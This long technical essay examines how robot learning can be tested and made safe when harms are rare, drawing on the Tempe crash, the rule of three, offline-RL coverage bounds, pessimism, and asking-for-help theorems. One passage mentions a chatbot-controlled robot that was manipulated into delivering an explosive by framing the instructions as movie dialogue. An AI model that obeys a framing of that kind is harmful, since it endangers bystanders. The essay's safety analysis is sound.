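Case reports rarely include the number of similar trials that went well, but the report on Tempe does. Uber's test fleet had travelled the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, which gives a rate of roughly one death per 50,000 circuits. Because this estimate is based on a single death, the standard 95 per cent interval is very wide, from about one death in 9,000 circuits to one in 2 million. The estimate is also biased upwards, because the death is the reason for looking at this route rather than the others Uber used.

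Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash. Other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of them, and a passer-by vandalised it in two. The test car hit a bent post in one of the remaining incidents and a parked car in the other. None involved a collision with a pedestrian, so a team that studied only its past incidents would have had no reason to prioritise pedestrian collisions.

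Comparing injury rates can also change conclusions about how machines affect safety. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran that compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The researchers found evidence that a faster pace of work contributed to the increase. Individual accident reports would probably not have revealed either effect. Because the study covers robots in ordinary use, it can't be used to estimate the injury rate for robots in training.

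Robot laboratories could publish the equivalent figures for trials: hours run, times a person stepped in, objects broken and people struck. Driverless car fleets already produce such records on a large scale.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose that each trial has a probability *p* of hurting someone, and that the trials are independent. The chance of at least one injury in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

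If each trial carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, the chance of at least one injury in a thousand trials is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. So a team has more than a one in three chance of completing all thousand without an injury, and might then wrongly conclude that its robot is much safer than it is.

To find out what a clean record does establish, ask how large *p* could be before the record became implausible. At the usual 95 per cent level, the limit is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

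(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the statistical rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without an injury to show with 95% confidence that a robot hurts someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. At five minutes each, those trials take 2,500 hours. If one injury occurs, testers need about 47,000 trials in total.

The test is also hard to pass. A robot whose true risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without an incident. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would need a true risk of about 1 in 285,000. If developers retrain the policy halfway through, they cannot, without further assumptions, use the earlier trials to estimate the risk of the robot they plan to release.

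*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) discusses this difficulty as part of the "curse of rarity". In fields with high safety standards, dangerous events are rare, so most of the available data contain little information about them. The problem affects training as well as testing. In reinforcement learning, a batch of rollouts is used to estimate how to adjust the policy. If harm occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 rollouts contain no harm and give no direct information on how to avoid it. The remaining batch may produce a large correction based on a single accident. He and colleagues write that, for self-driving cars, the variance of these estimates grows exponentially as safety-critical data become rarer. A policy is therefore harder to make safer once it is already fairly safe.

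They conclude that developers should stop trying to prove that a complex robot is safe in every possible scenario. Developers should instead prove that its average risk is below a threshold:

E[*f*(*s*)] < *θ*, with scenarios *s* drawn from *P*(*s*)

Here *P*(*s*) is how often each scenario occurs where the robot will work, *f*(*s*) is 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't, and *θ* is the acceptable risk. They cite a threshold for aircraft of one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft meets it through test flights alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or over 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop. Evidence for such low risks has to combine real trials with models of some kind.

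Under this definition, thirty thousand safe trials in a laboratory kitchen put an upper limit on the risk only for scenarios drawn the way the laboratory drew them. If no toddler ever entered the kitchen, the trials provide no direct evidence about toddlers. The simplified *f*(*s*) counts a broken cup and a fractured skull as equal failures, although He and colleagues allow for a version that weights failures by severity.

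### Making trials safer

Trials don't have to expose people to the full danger of a bad policy. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that researchers have traditionally tested robots in factories and laboratories, where they could keep people away and press an emergency stop. The survey also lists springy joints that absorb shocks, soft materials, sensors that halt the arm on contact, limits on speed and torque, and virtual fences. These measures limit the harm from a bad action even if the policy does not identify it as bad. But an emergency stop is a poor safeguard when a robot is holding a hot pan over someone's lap. Kojima and colleagues see much room for research on robots in physical contact with people.

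Written rules can screen out dangerous tasks before the robot starts. Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale with AutoRT, a system it described in 2024. A vision-language model described what the robot saw, and a language model proposed tasks under a "robot constitution" that ruled out any involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months, AutoRT directed 52 robots in office buildings, up to 20 at a time, and collected about 77,000 trials. The robots also stopped if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a person with a physical off switch kept them in sight.

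Google DeepMind reported that AutoRT had operated safely. If that means no injuries in 77,000 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 26,000 on the risk of injury per trial. But a hand-written routine controlled the robot in roughly 73,000 of those trials, people controlled it remotely in about 3,000, and RT-2, a learned generalist policy, controlled it in fewer than 1,000. For RT-2 alone, the upper bound is about 1 in 300.

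Written rules remain a common proposal. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises a paper in *Science Robotics* that recommends combining them with checks at several stages of the robot's software and with training data about safety. One reason to add to the rules is a case the researchers cite, in which someone got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as movie dialogue. The proposal doesn't include trials that measure how much the three layers reduce harm.

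Another approach lets the policy act until a person sees trouble coming. In HIL-SERL, a 2024 method from Jianlan Luo, Sergey Levine and others, a robot arm practised by reinforcement learning while an operator watched and took over when needed. The software learned from both the robot's attempts and the operator's corrections. On tasks such as inserting computer memory and assembling furniture, the policies reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training, and operators intervened less often as training went on. So real-world practice can be short if the task is narrow and the bench is well prepared. But the main results are about success and speed, and a few hours of practice are far too short to measure rare harm.

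Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea in 2025 to π*0.6, a generalist policy. It trained the policy on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who took over by remote control. The company reported that this more than doubled hourly completions on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Robotic Data Inoculation gives an unready policy less freedom to do damage than this method does, because a person steers throughout.

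A takeover works only if a person or a piece of software notices the problem in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* presents a software monitor called Sentinel, which needs no examples of failure. Many robot policies plan a short stretch of movement, carry out part of it and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts differ sharply, the policy is probably behaving erratically. A vision-language model separately checks whether the task is progressing. Such a monitor could reduce reliance on a human supervisor's vigilance, which failed in Tempe. But neither check is likely to catch a robot that smoothly sets a plastic bowl on a hot hob, because its plans may be consistent and it may appear to be making good progress.

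Software can also learn to take over when the estimated risk gets too high. In Recovery RL, published by Brijen Thananjeyan, Ashwin Balakrishna and colleagues in 2021, one policy pursues the task and another steers the robot back to safety. In an obstacle-avoidance task on a real robot, the method achieved about three times as good a trade-off between successes and violations as the next best method. It estimates risk from examples of violations that the researchers collect beforehand. Letting a robot arm bump into a block does almost no harm, but researchers would have to find a harmless substitute for examples of a robot scalding a child.

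### What happens to the dangerous examples

If AutoRT's rules worked as intended, no robot learned to carry a knife or hand a cup to a person in any of its 77,000 trials. Using unbreakable dishes has a similar drawback, because a robot can squeeze a plastic tumbler hard enough to break a glass one and the trial still counts as a success. Engineers can partly correct this by measuring grip force and labelling any force that would break real glass as a failure, but they need to know the breaking point first.

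Human takeover preserves more useful training data because the recording shows the robot getting into trouble and a person getting it out, and omits only the injury. That is enough for many hazards. For example, a policy can learn to turn a pan handle away from a child without any example of a burn. But the quality of the data depends on when the supervisor steps in. Intervening too early marks harmless situations as dangerous and may make the robot too cautious, while waiting for clearer evidence increases the risk of harm. Theorists have proved that asking for help can keep a learner safe under certain assumptions, usually including that the helper knows the right answer.

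Robots also need to know what to do after something has gone wrong. A policy may need examples of dangerous situations to learn this, but it doesn't necessarily have to cause them, so the training circle is weaker here than it first appears. For example, to teach a robot to deal with broken glass, engineers can scatter the pieces on the floor of an empty kitchen, without having the robot drop a glass or putting anyone at risk of stepping on it.

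People's reactions are much harder to stage. A mannequin can't grab the gripper or run towards the noise. Adults can act out some of these reactions with a slow, padded robot. No responsible team will test how a small child behaves when a full-strength robot makes a mistake, so researchers must either predict that behavior or go without the data.

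## Theory: what past data can say about actions never tried

If past data could reliably predict the results of untried actions, the second premise of the training circle, that only real-world trials can supply the examples a policy needs, would be false. Theorists have proved a good deal about what a learner can infer from a fixed set of records, and the main obstacle to such predictions is easy to explain without mathematics.

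### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose a robot has picked up one kind of wine glass a million times, never squeezing with more than 10 newtons of force, about the weight of a litre of water. Its engineers want to know what would happen at 20 newtons. Consider two possible worlds: a sturdy world, where the glass survives, and a brittle world, where it shatters. At forces up to 10 newtons, the glass behaves identically in both worlds, including how often it slips.

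The million records are equally likely in both worlds, so a prediction method that uses only these records must give the same answer in both. If its predicted chance of breakage is *q*, its error is *q* in the sturdy world and 1 − *q* in the brittle world, and at least one of these is a half or more. In the worst case, no such method can do better than a coin toss, even with a billion more records of gentle grips.

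Most adults would still predict, correctly, that a hard enough squeeze breaks a wine glass. They know this from other glasses and brittle things, and they assume this glass is similar. A physics simulator has the same kind of assumption built into its equations and the breaking strength someone entered. A world model trained on web video depends on the kitchen's glasses behaving like those in the videos. Such assumptions can be very good. Someone had to break a glass to learn them, but that could be done without a robot or bystanders.

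A weaker assumption is that small changes in an action have small effects. If engineers knew that each extra newton of grip force raises the chance of breakage by at most one percentage point, they could conclude that a 20-newton grip is at most 10 percentage points more likely to break a glass than a 10-newton grip. But glass tends to fail suddenly once the stress passes a threshold, so a realistic limit on the change per newton would be too high to rule out any breakage rate.

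The same difficulty arises when the action is familiar but the circumstances are new. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work in the general population. It must choose between them for patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Of the original patients, 40 per cent already had that blood pressure. Among them, treatment A worked for half and treatment B worked for all.

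Nobody knows how the other 60 per cent would have responded at the new blood pressure. Treatment A's success rate could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if it would have failed for all of them, to 80 per cent, if it would have worked for all of them. Treatment B's could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. The old data narrow the range for each treatment, but either could still be the better one. Bellot and his co-authors use the example to show how hard it is to predict what an AI system will choose, though a doctor with the same records would be equally unsure. The robot faces the same problem when a glass it has gripped the same way thousands of times is now wet.

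A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, warn that identifiability may fail in many real settings and that people often cannot verify the assumptions behind it. They suggest relying more on experiments, since a robot can test a causal prediction by acting on it, in reality or in simulation. For a dangerous action, however, a real test is the risky trial that prediction was meant to replace, and a simulated test depends on the simulator's assumptions.

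### How much coverage a policy needs

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of learners that receive a fixed set of records and must produce a policy without further trials. Its theorems replace the all-or-nothing question of whether anyone has tried an action with a measure of how often. Let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the share of recorded steps in which the robot was in situation *s* and took action *a*. Let *d*(*s*, *a*) be the share of steps in which a new policy would do so. Then define

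*C* = the largest value of *d*(*s*, *a*) / *μ*(*s*, *a*)

over all situations and actions that the policy would encounter. The coverage condition requires *C* to be finite, so the records must contain everything the policy would do, in the situations where it would do it. If the policy would use a grip on every glass and the records contain that grip for one glass in a thousand, *C* is at least 1,000. If the records never contain it, *C* is infinite.

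With *N* recorded steps, some learning methods are guaranteed to fall short of such a policy by at most an amount proportional to √(*C*/*N*), ignoring factors for the length of the task and the number of situations. In 2021, Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that when *C* is 2 or more, no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks substantially faster. An action that is a thousand times rarer in the data than in the policy therefore requires about a thousand times as much data.

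The grip example shows where the bound comes from. To estimate how often a firm grip breaks a glass to within five percentage points, engineers need up to about 400 attempts. That takes about 400,000 records if one in a thousand contains a firm grip, and 400 million if one in a million does. At that point, it would be far easier to test firm grips on glasses in an empty room.

Fortunately, the condition applies to single steps, not to whole rollouts. A robot that chooses between two grips at each of 50 steps has more than a quadrillion possible sequences, too many for any data set to contain. But if earlier choices don't affect how the next grip turns out, records of 100 kinds of step are enough to predict every sequence. This is why splicing recorded episodes is worthwhile. A world model can legitimately predict a long rollout that nobody has seen if somebody has recorded each of its parts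 under similar conditions.

Even good coverage is not always enough. Many methods learn only a value for each action, meaning the total reward it leads to, without predicting what will happen. Dylan Foster and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a method can need a number of records that grows with the number of possible situations, even if the records cover every action well and the correct values are among the candidates it searches. A robot that sees through cameras almost never receives the same image twice, so it could need more records than anyone could collect. Developers have to assume some further structure, such as that two images of the same glass call for the same grip.

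### How errors build up

Even with good coverage, a learned model makes some mistakes, and it can make one at every step of a rollout. Suppose that each predicted step is wrong with probability at most 0.01, whatever happened before it. The risk accumulates over steps as the risk of injury does over trials, so the probability of at least one mistake in a 50-step rollout can be as high as 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. At ten steps a second, that rollout covers only five seconds. Over a two-minute task, the same error rate would allow a mistake in practically every rollout.

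To keep the figure for 50 steps below 1 per cent, the model could make at most one mistake in 5,000 steps. Many mistakes, such as putting a shadow in the wrong place, don't matter. A robot can also look at the real scene every second or so and start a new prediction from there, which prevents small errors from accumulating. But this helps little with an action that does its damage in a single step, such as breaking a glass, because the camera shows the error only after the damage is done.

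The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in their work on reinforcement learning, converts errors in single steps into an error in a policy's overall score. Let *ε* be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any result of a single step. Suppose that a rollout lasts *H* steps and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Write *J* for the policy's expected total reward. One version of the lemma is

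|*J*(real) − *J*(model)| ≤ *ε* · *H*(*H* − 1)/2

The proof bounds the probability that prediction and reality have diverged before each step. Nine transitions precede the tenth step, so that probability is at most 9*ε*. If they have diverged, the predicted reward at that step is off by at most 1. Adding up the resulting error bounds for every step gives the formula. With *ε* = 0.01 and *H* = 50, the predicted score can be wrong by up to 12.25 points out of 50. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the possible error.

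The problem is worse for safety, because a model with that step error could predict no injuries for a policy that injures someone in up to 39 per cent of its 50-step rollouts. To show by prediction alone that the risk of injury per rollout is below 1 in 10,000, engineers would need a model that predicts no injuries and has a step error of no more than about two in a million. These are worst cases, in which every error hides an injury, and a typical model would do much better. But a safety guarantee has to cover the worst case unless somebody can justify excluding it.

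Engineers also have to know *ε*, which they usually measure on recorded steps kept out of the training data. But the lemma depends on the error along the new policy's path, where the average can be up to *C* times as large, by the definition of *C*. If the average error on the records is 1 per cent and *C* is 1,000, the accuracy on recorded data guarantees nothing about the new policy.

### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

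When developers optimise a policy inside a model, it can run into the model's errors not only by chance but also because optimisation selects whatever scores best, and a policy can score well by benefiting from a mistake in the model.

A robot might have 100 ways of carrying a tray, each of which succeeds half the time. A world model estimates each success rate with an independent error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about 75 per cent. A developer who picks that method will expect a success rate of 75 per cent and get 50. With 10,000 methods, the highest estimate would be close to 90 per cent. Adding candidates makes the highest estimate less accurate because each one is another chance for a large overestimate.

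Errors in a real model aren't independent, and they tend to be largest where the data are thinnest. Suppose that in the robot's records, glasses slip less often as the grip tightens from 4 to 10 newtons, and none break. A model trained on these records may well extend the trend and predict that 20 newtons is safer still. A policy optimised inside that model would then learn to use more force than any recorded grip, and its score in the model would keep rising as the grip tightened.

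### Pessimism and its cost

The standard remedy is pessimism, which means penalising actions that the records cover poorly. In a simple version, the learner subtracts 1/√*n* from an action's recorded success rate, where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the data. The scores below use invented figures for three grips.

| Grip | Recorded attempts | Recorded success | Penalty | Score |
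|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 10,000 | 90% | 1 point | 89% |
| Medium | 100 | 93% | 10 points | 83% |
| Firm | 0 | None | Counts as a failure | 0% |

The learner chooses the gentle grip although the medium one has the better record. Pessimism also reduces the coverage required. Without it, the records must cover every policy that might look attractive in the model, including the bad ones. A pessimistic learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as a good policy as long as the records cover that one policy. Demonstrations by competent people are a natural source of such records.

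With a learned world model, developers can't simply count the attempts for each camera image, so they need another way to recognise poor coverage. MOReL, a 2020 method from Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, trains several models on the same data and compares their predictions. Where the predictions differ strongly, the imagined rollout ends with a large penalty, so the policy learns to avoid those situations. However, models trained on the same million gentle grips could all extend the same trend because of their similar design, and predict that 20 newtons is safe without any evidence about firm grips.

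A robot with a pessimistic policy never learns the uncovered action. If a cast-iron pan needs a firm grip, the robot will either leave it on the stove or pick it up gently and drop it. Another year of use adds more gentle grips to the records but no firm ones, so ordinary use never supplies the missing data.

Pessimism also gives poor guidance when every option is unfamiliar. If a toddler grabs the robot's arm and the records contain nothing similar, holding still, letting go and pulling back all carry large penalties, and their ranking is unreliable. Engineers can add a rule that the robot should hold still, but that rule comes from their judgement, not from the records.

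*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which a perfectly rational learner also stops exploring. One action always gives half a point. The other gives nothing at first but might, from some unknown moment, give a full point forever. At the start, trying the second action once is worth losing half a point. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the larger reward will ever come falls to about 1 per cent, and the agent does best never to try again. In that 1 per cent of cases, it misses a permanent improvement. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given what they prove about the alternative.

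### Exploration and traps

The alternative is to let the agent explore. Most theory about exploration assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, either because someone resets it or because it can get from any situation to any other. A shattered glass or a scalded hand violates that assumption. Theorists call a situation the agent can't recover from a "trap".

Cohen and colleagues asked what happens to an exploring agent when traps exist. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best available from its current situation. This standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with what is still possible, so an agent stuck in a trap where nothing it does matters counts as optimal.

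Their proof uses another pair of worlds. Suppose the agent tries some course of action 100 times and then never again. A second world matches the real one until the 101st attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it would never make that attempt in the second one either, and would fall short of optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every world must therefore keep returning to every course of action. If one of these has at least a probability *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving *k* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)^*k*, which shrinks towards zero as *k* grows.

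Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated (no longer able to cause its own destruction). One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never found out because he never tried.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment yields nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. More importantly for robotics, it also assumes that the agent cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. A kitchen robot doesn't need to perform well in a world where squeezing a glass for the 101st time brings permanently high rewards. Engineers can exclude such worlds beforehand, but they then depend on their assumptions about which worlds are possible, as they did with the glass. The theorem describes only what happens eventually,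 so it doesn't estimate the risk in a robot's first thousand trials.

The result holds for any event, including injury to a child as well as destruction of the robot. An agent of this kind either causes the event or permanently loses the opportunity to do so. This is a reason to remove the opportunity, for example by training in a locked room, rather than rely on the agent to be careful. Cohen and colleagues compare this to how parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child might break an arm but not a neck. Parents hope that by the time the child leaves, it has learned enough to judge the remaining dangers without testing them.

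### Asking for help

A robot can also learn about dangers by asking someone who already knows them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult a mentor before it acts. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole period safely. The agent never sees the probabilities, and when it asks, it learns only which action the mentor would take. The goal is to become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

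Their first theorem shows that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking the mentor falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one region doesn't help in the others. The agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over a long enough period the chance of a catastrophe approaches certainty.

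The positive theorem adds assumptions that exclude such a patchwork. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a family of policies that the agent knows beforehand and that is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. The problem must also satisfy what Plaut and his co-authors call local generalization, which means that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They write the condition as

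|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*, *x*′)| ≤ *L* · distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here *m*(*x*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent follows the mentor's advice for situation *x*, *m*(*x*, *x*′) is the probability when it uses advice meant for *x*′ instead, and *L* is a constant.

Under these assumptions, a simple algorithm works. The agent mostly follows a standard learning method but occasionally asks the mentor questions at random times. Before acting, it also checks how far the present situation is from the nearest one in which the mentor chose the same action, and asks if the distance is too great. As the period gets longer, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

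The guaranteed limits on the extra risk and on the rate of asking fall very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With *n* numbers and *T* steps, the limit on the extra risk shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)). For *n* = 10, halving that limit takes about two million times as many steps, and halving the limit on the rate of asking takes about four trillion times as many. A camera image contains many thousands of numbers. These are worst-case limits, so a practical robot could do much better, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

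Local generalization is also a strong assumption in a kitchen. To a camera, a warm hob looks almost the same as a cold one, and the mentor has often put plastic bowls on the cold one. An algorithm that compares images would treat the situation as familiar and put a bowl on the warm hob without asking. Plaut and colleagues address this by letting the description of a situation include anything relevant, such as the hob's temperature. This works only if someone has thought to include temperature or the robot has learned that it matters.

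In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing a job well. They start with a puzzle they call "Heaven or Hell", in which an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot know which is which without outside information. They prove that, under similar assumptions, an agent with a mentor can approach the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

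Cohen and colleagues propose a mentored agent called Mentee, which queries its mentor when the expected information gain is high. They tested it in a simulated ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. The mentor had the traps' locations and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee queried it on about 7 per cent of steps and collected more reward than the mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe, because it can still enter a trap when it acts on mistaken beliefs.

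These results weaken the training circle more than data alone can. A robot that asks a mentor before squeezing a glass can avoid breaking it without learning that 20 newtons is too much. The mentor supplies a safe action but doesn't predict what the dangerous one would have done, so the robot still cannot tell the sturdy world from the brittle one. It doesn't need to as long as the mentor knows a grip that works, but for a new material or an unfamiliar machine, there may be no mentor who does.

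### General agents and the source of their knowledge

Some developers hope to train only a policy, without a world model, but two theoretical results suggest that a sufficiently capable policy would contain one anyway. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, meaning a model of what affects what. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that stay in one environment and pursue many different goals.

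The later proof shows how to extract the model by offering the agent choices. For example, an experimenter tells a robot that if it first turns left, it succeeds if a glass slips on at most 10 of its next 100 lifts, and if it first turns right, it succeeds if the glass slips more often than that. A competent robot will turn towards the more likely outcome. The experimenter then repeats the offer with different thresholds, and the threshold at which the robot switches direction gives an estimate of how often the glass slips. The same procedure works for the result of any action in any situation.

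If *P* is the true probability of a result, the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

where *n* is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and *δ* limits how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. For *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, a slip that happens one time in ten comes out correct to within about 4.5 percentage points. An accident that happens once in 1,000 times can be off by nearly five times its own probability. An agent could therefore be this capable and still treat the accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn rare transitions, which for a household robot would include many of the dangerous ones.

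The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that each can be reached from every other, so a broken glass would have to be repairable. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, but keeps both assumptions. The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind needs no model.

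Both results start with an agent that is already competent and derive what it must know, but they don't identify where that knowledge comes from. If competence in the kitchen includes handling glasses at 20 newtons, the agent must have learned whether it is in the sturdy world or the brittle one, and it cannot have learned this from records of gentle grips. Training a policy directly, without an explicit model, therefore still requires coverage.

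Richens and colleagues trained their experimental agents on long sequences of random actions in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, where no action could do permanent damage. In a real kitchen, random actions would include squeezing the glass as hard as the gripper can. Richens and colleagues still expect that agents in domains too complex to model in advance will need some learning through live interaction.

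## Counterfactual prediction tested in replayable simulators

The results on coverage concern what generally follows an action. After an accident, people often ask about one particular event, such as whether the glass that slipped last night would have stayed in a firmer grip. No real recording contains the answer, because nobody can rerun the event with a different grip. Within a simulated run, researchers can restore an earlier moment, continue with a different action, and check a counterfactual prediction against the outcome.

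### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. For a robot that handles glasses, they might be:

- **Association:** of the recorded glasses that someone gripped firmly, how many broke?
- **Intervention:** if the robot grips the next glass firmly, how likely is it to break?
- **Counterfactual:** a glass slipped from a gentle grip last night. Would it have slipped from a firm one?

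Association can mislead when whoever chose the recorded actions had information that the recordings lack. Suppose half the glasses in a kitchen are thick and never break, while the other half are thin and break in 30 per cent of firm grips. A person steering the robot can see the difference, but it doesn't show in the robot's camera images. The person grips 90 per cent of the thick glasses firmly but only 10 per cent of the thin ones. In the records, 3 per cent of firm grips break the glass, but a robot that gripped every glass firmly would break 15 per cent.

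*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves that association and intervention agree under standard assumptions, mainly that the recorded history contains everything that influenced the choice of action and that the data include every action in question. Logs of a robot's own policy can meet the first assumption because the policy acts only on inputs that the robot can record. Human demonstrations often don't meet that assumption.

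The answer to a counterfactual question also depends on what actually happened, and Pearl's method for finding it has three steps. Suppose a dry glass slips if the robot grips it with less than 4 newtons, a damp one with less than 6 and a soapy one with less than 9. In this kitchen, 80 per cent of the glasses are dry, 15 per cent damp and 5 per cent soapy, and the robot can't tell which is which. Last night it gripped a glass with 5 newtons, and the glass slipped.

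1. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances from the outcome. A dry glass would have held, so this one was damp (75 per cent) or soapy (25 per cent).
2. Action replaces the grip of 5 newtons with another, say 7.
3. Prediction works out the result in the inferred circumstances. At 7 newtons a damp glass holds and a soapy one slips, so the chance of a slip is 25 per cent.

An engineer who ignored last night's slip would estimate a 5 per cent chance of a slip at 7 newtons, because 5 per cent of the glasses in the kitchen are soapy. That estimate is right for the next glass but too low for the one that fell.

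Zhang and colleagues write the same distinction for a recorded drive. Let *H* be the history that the real and imagined drives share, *F*⁺ what the camera recorded afterwards, *a*′ the alternative action and *Y* the resulting video. Then

direct prediction: *p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′)

counterfactual prediction: *p*(*Y* under *a*′ | *H*, *F*⁺)

Direct and counterfactual prediction both average over the possible states of the world, *w*. Direct prediction weights each state by *p*(*w* | *H*), and counterfactual prediction weights it by *p*(*w* | *H*, *F*⁺). Their answers can differ whenever the later recording contains information about *w* that the history does not. A robot deciding what to do next has no *F*⁺ yet, so it has to use direct prediction.

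### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

The recipe gave an exact answer for the wet glass because the example assumed that every glass has a fixed threshold. Data alone can't establish such an assumption. Let *a* be 0 for a gentle grip and 1 for a firm one, let *Y* be 1 if the glass slips, and let *U* be a fair coin that nobody sees. In one model, *Y* = *U*, so the grip makes no difference. In the other, *Y* = *U* xor *a*, so a firm grip reverses what would have happened with a gentle one.

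| Hidden coin | Gentle grip, both models | Firm grip if *Y* = *U* | Firm grip if *Y* = *U* xor *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Holds | Holds | Slips |
| 1 | Slips | Slips | Holds |

In both models, the gentle and firm grips each let half of all glasses slip. Even a billion real trials with randomly chosen grips would fit both models equally well. But if a glass slipped from a gentle grip last night, the coin was 1, and the models make opposite predictions about whether a firm grip would have held it. Testing the glass at 20 newtons would have settled the question in the sturdy and brittle worlds, but no test can settle it here, because the robot can try only one grip on each glass in the circumstances of that moment.

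Yang and colleagues prove a version of this result for noise that follows a bell curve. They conclude that ordinary records can determine the average effect of switching actions, but not how many individual cases the switch would harm.

Data do limit the individual answers. In the kitchen with wet glasses, 20 per cent slip at 5 newtons and 5 per cent at 7. From those two figures alone, the chance that last night's glass, which slipped at 5 newtons, would also have slipped at 7 could be anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent. If a firmer grip never makes a glass slip when a weaker one would have held it, the chance is exactly 25 per cent. Most engineers would accept that assumption, but it comes from their understanding of friction, not from the two figures.

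When harms are rare, these limits are far more useful for planning than for assigning blame. Suppose two grips each break one glass in 100. Whatever the hidden causes are, at most one glass in 100 would survive the first grip but break under the second. But for a glass that has already broken, the chance that the other grip would have saved it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Replaying drives under another action

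Developers of driving world models often say their models can answer counterfactual questions. Zhang and colleagues note that the paper introducing Vista, a publicly released model, claims it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability". The usual method is direct prediction, in which the model is given a recorded history and a new route for the car. To measure how much this method misses, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene repeatedly.

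The team set up 72 starting arrangements in three simulated towns. In each, another vehicle pulls out of a side street, cuts in ahead or brakes. They made 186 cases from these arrangements and ran each case three times. The first run produced the recording. In the second, the test car sped up, slowed down or stopped while the other vehicle behaved as before, which gave the true counterfactual. In the third, the test car repeated its new action, but the other vehicle never pulled out, cut in or braked. All three runs shared 1.5 seconds of history, and the team scored the one second that followed.

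The main score compares each predicted video with the second and third runs. It measures their similarity using DINOv2, an image-recognition network that converts the frames into lists of numbers. A prediction scores 1 if it matches the true counterfactual, 0 if it matches the run without the event, and 0.5 if it resembles both equally.

| What the other vehicle did | Vista, direct | Vista, with recording | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with recording |
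|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled out of a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Cut in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
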